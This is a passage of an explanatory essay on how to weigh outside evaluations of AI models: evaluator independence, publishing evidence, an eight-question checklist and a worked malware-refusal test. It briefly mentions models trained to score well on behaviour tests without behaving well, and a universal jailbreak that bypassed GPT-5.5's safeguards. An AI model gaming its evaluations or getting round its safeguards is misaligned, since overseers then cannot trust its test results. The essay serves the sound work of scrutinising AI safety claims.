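|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 70% | 70% |
| After a favourable report | 91% | 76% |
| After an unfavourable report | 23% | 28% |

A favourable report from an evaluator dependent on the developer barely changes the reader's mind. An unfavourable one is nearly as informative as it would be from any other evaluator, because an evaluator biased towards its client seldom criticises it without cause. This assumes the reader knows which finding the developer wanted, which was not obvious in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

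The reader would need five favourable reports from dependent evaluators to become as confident as after one from the independent evaluator, and that assumes the five don't tend to make the same mistakes. A long list of outside testers in a system card can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

A missing report can also be evidence. Suppose the reader knows that the dependent evaluator finished its work and that the developer would block only an unfavourable report. If no report appears, the reader's confidence should fall to 28%, just as if the unfavourable report had been published. A reader who never heard about the evaluation would mistakenly stay at 70%, which advance registration would prevent.

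All the rates in this example are invented. Nobody knows the real rates for AI evaluations, because measuring them would require finding out later which claims were true. The researchers in Gujarat could do something similar for pollution. Their measurements imply that at most 44% of the plants that passed for particulate matter under the old system were actually within the limit, compared with about 41% of all plants, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a pass.

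### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Readers would depend much less on guesses about an evaluator's reliability if they could examine its evidence. Cotra argued for this in September, speaking for herself and not for METR. She thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Companies report scores on tests of how well their models behave, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests.

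Under these conditions, an evaluator that publishes only a verdict is asking readers to trust its judgement on an unsolved scientific problem. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, gathering much more concrete evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge both the conclusion and the evaluator.

She expects other benefits too. AI companies find it socially and legally hard to share details privately, so they learn mostly from what their competitors publish. Scientists outside the companies could also contribute more to safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from moving fast than the companies' staff do.

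The main objection is confidentiality, which for Anthropic covers commercial details, such as its computing power and training, and information that would help criminals. Cotra partly accepts this and expects some redactions to protect intellectual property. Evaluators also don't have time to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra considers a fairly good example of openness, left out its prompts and code.

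The objection is very strong for dangerous details, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model. It is weaker for trade secrets, where the developer is mainly protecting itself, unless publishing them would speed up a race between companies.

It also conflicts with one of Cotra's benefits, since she wants competitors to learn from what evaluators publish. Competitors could use details of how a company catches misbehaving models to make their own safer, but details of how it trains models faster would help them race. METR's November assessment was about the speed of research, which is probably the hardest subject to be open about. A company that redacted most of the evidence about its safety monitoring would have a much weaker excuse, unless the details would help someone evade the monitoring.

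An evaluator could also compromise between publishing a figure and hiding it by giving a range, publishing the figure a year later when competitors have less use for it, or stating whether the missing evidence raised or lowered its estimate. Cotra's argument seems right as a default, with the developer having to justify each exception. For now, though, reports will often omit important evidence, so readers will have to judge the evaluator as well as the report.

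### What to ask, and in what order

Scope comes first, because a report that does not address the claim can't support it however honest the evaluator is.

1. Does the evaluation cover what the headline claims? It helps to write down the headline and then, next to it, the version, risks and conditions that the evaluator tested. If the two differ, the remaining questions concern only the narrower claim.

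2. How did the developer select this evaluator and this report? If an evaluator from last year's system card is missing from this year's, the developer should explain why. Otherwise, readers can't rule out opinion shopping.

3. How much would the evaluator lose if the developer walked away? The developer's share of the evaluator's income is more useful than the size of the fee. Donations from the developer's staff, free computing and other business between the two also count.

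4. What did the evaluator see for itself? When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own. The agreement was unpaid, but a reader who stopped at the question about money would have missed that most of the evidence came from the developer.

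5. What could the developer remove, what did it remove, and did that matter to the conclusions? If the developer could edit the text as well as cut it, as Anthropic could in the Mythos 5.1 summary, the wording is partly the developer's.

6. What ties do the people who did the work have to the developer? Past jobs, job offers, shares and close relatives are the main ones. A general statement that "some staff" have ties does not answer the question.

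7. Has the evaluator ever published something that a client disliked? METR has, for example in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. A run of favourable reports is a mild warning. With the invented rates above, an independent evaluator would report favourably on five typical claims in a row about 16% of the time and a dependent one about 51% of the time. But a firm could also have such a record because only developers with good systems hire it.

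8. Can somebody else repeat the test, and has anyone done so? Epoch's lead mathematician rightly said that Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's first o3 score until it had tested the model itself. If a second team with no ties to the developer gets the same result, the first team's ties matter much less.

Few reports will answer all eight questions. A missing answer should count more heavily against a report when it would have been easy to give. An evaluator can disclose who paid in one sentence, so leaving that out is a bad sign. A missing replication should count less, because having another team repeat a month of work is expensive and most honest evaluators won't have managed it.

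### A report from a firm nobody knows

Suppose a developer releases a coding model and writes in the system card that "independent experts confirmed that the model refuses to help write malware". The experts are a two-person firm with no public reputation.

According to its eight-page report, the firm sent the model 400 requests for malicious code over nine days, all in English and each in a new conversation. The model refused 388 of them. The developer paid the firm a flat fee of $30,000. Before publication, the developer removed the wording of the 12 requests that worked. The firm discloses the fee and the removal, but not what share of its income comes from this developer.

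The headline fails the question about scope because the firm tested single requests, while a real attacker would keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts of the same kind may tend to fail together, so the true figure could be lower. Still, the report supports only the claim that a casual user who asks once, in English, will usually get a refusal, and it is closer to evidence against the claim in the system card than evidence for it.

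The redaction looks reasonable, because the 12 requests would help criminals. The firm could still share them privately with another evaluator. The missing income figure is a real gap, since $30,000 might be a tenth of the firm's annual income or nearly all of it.

The report would deserve more weight if the firm had written the 400 requests before it saw the model, and if its contract let it publish whatever it found. An earlier report in which it criticised a paying client would also help. Replication by a second team would help most. If that team sent the model 50 of the requests, chosen at random, one or two should succeed if the 3% figure is right. That is too few to confirm the figure, but if the true failure rate were 20%, about ten would succeed, and the team would know that something was wrong with the original result.

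The report would deserve less weight if the developer had supplied the requests, because the developer could have trained the model to refuse those specific requests. A pending job offer from the developer to one of the two evaluators would be another reason for caution. If readers learned that a different firm had tested the same model that month and the developer had not published the result, they should wonder what that firm found.

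### Small firms and famous names

This report deserves attention even though only two people wrote it, provided the method is sound and the firm has published enough detail for others to check it. With 12 successes in 400 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 2% to 5%, whatever the firm's size. A small firm may have more reason to please each client, but readers can check its income and its contract. Readers who ignore every small firm will miss these firms' unfavourable reports, which are often the most informative ones they produce.

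The opposite mistake is to trust a famous evaluator without reading the scope of its work, which is easy to do even when the evaluator is a government body. The UK's AI Security Institute has excellent technical staff and does not depend on OpenAI for its budget. When it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards in general rather than for a single request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launched version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified.

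However, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the Institute could not properly test that final version. The Institute's reputation is therefore a good reason to believe that the original flaw was real, but not that the repair worked. The only evidence readers had for the repair was OpenAI's account of its fix and of what its chosen testers had found.
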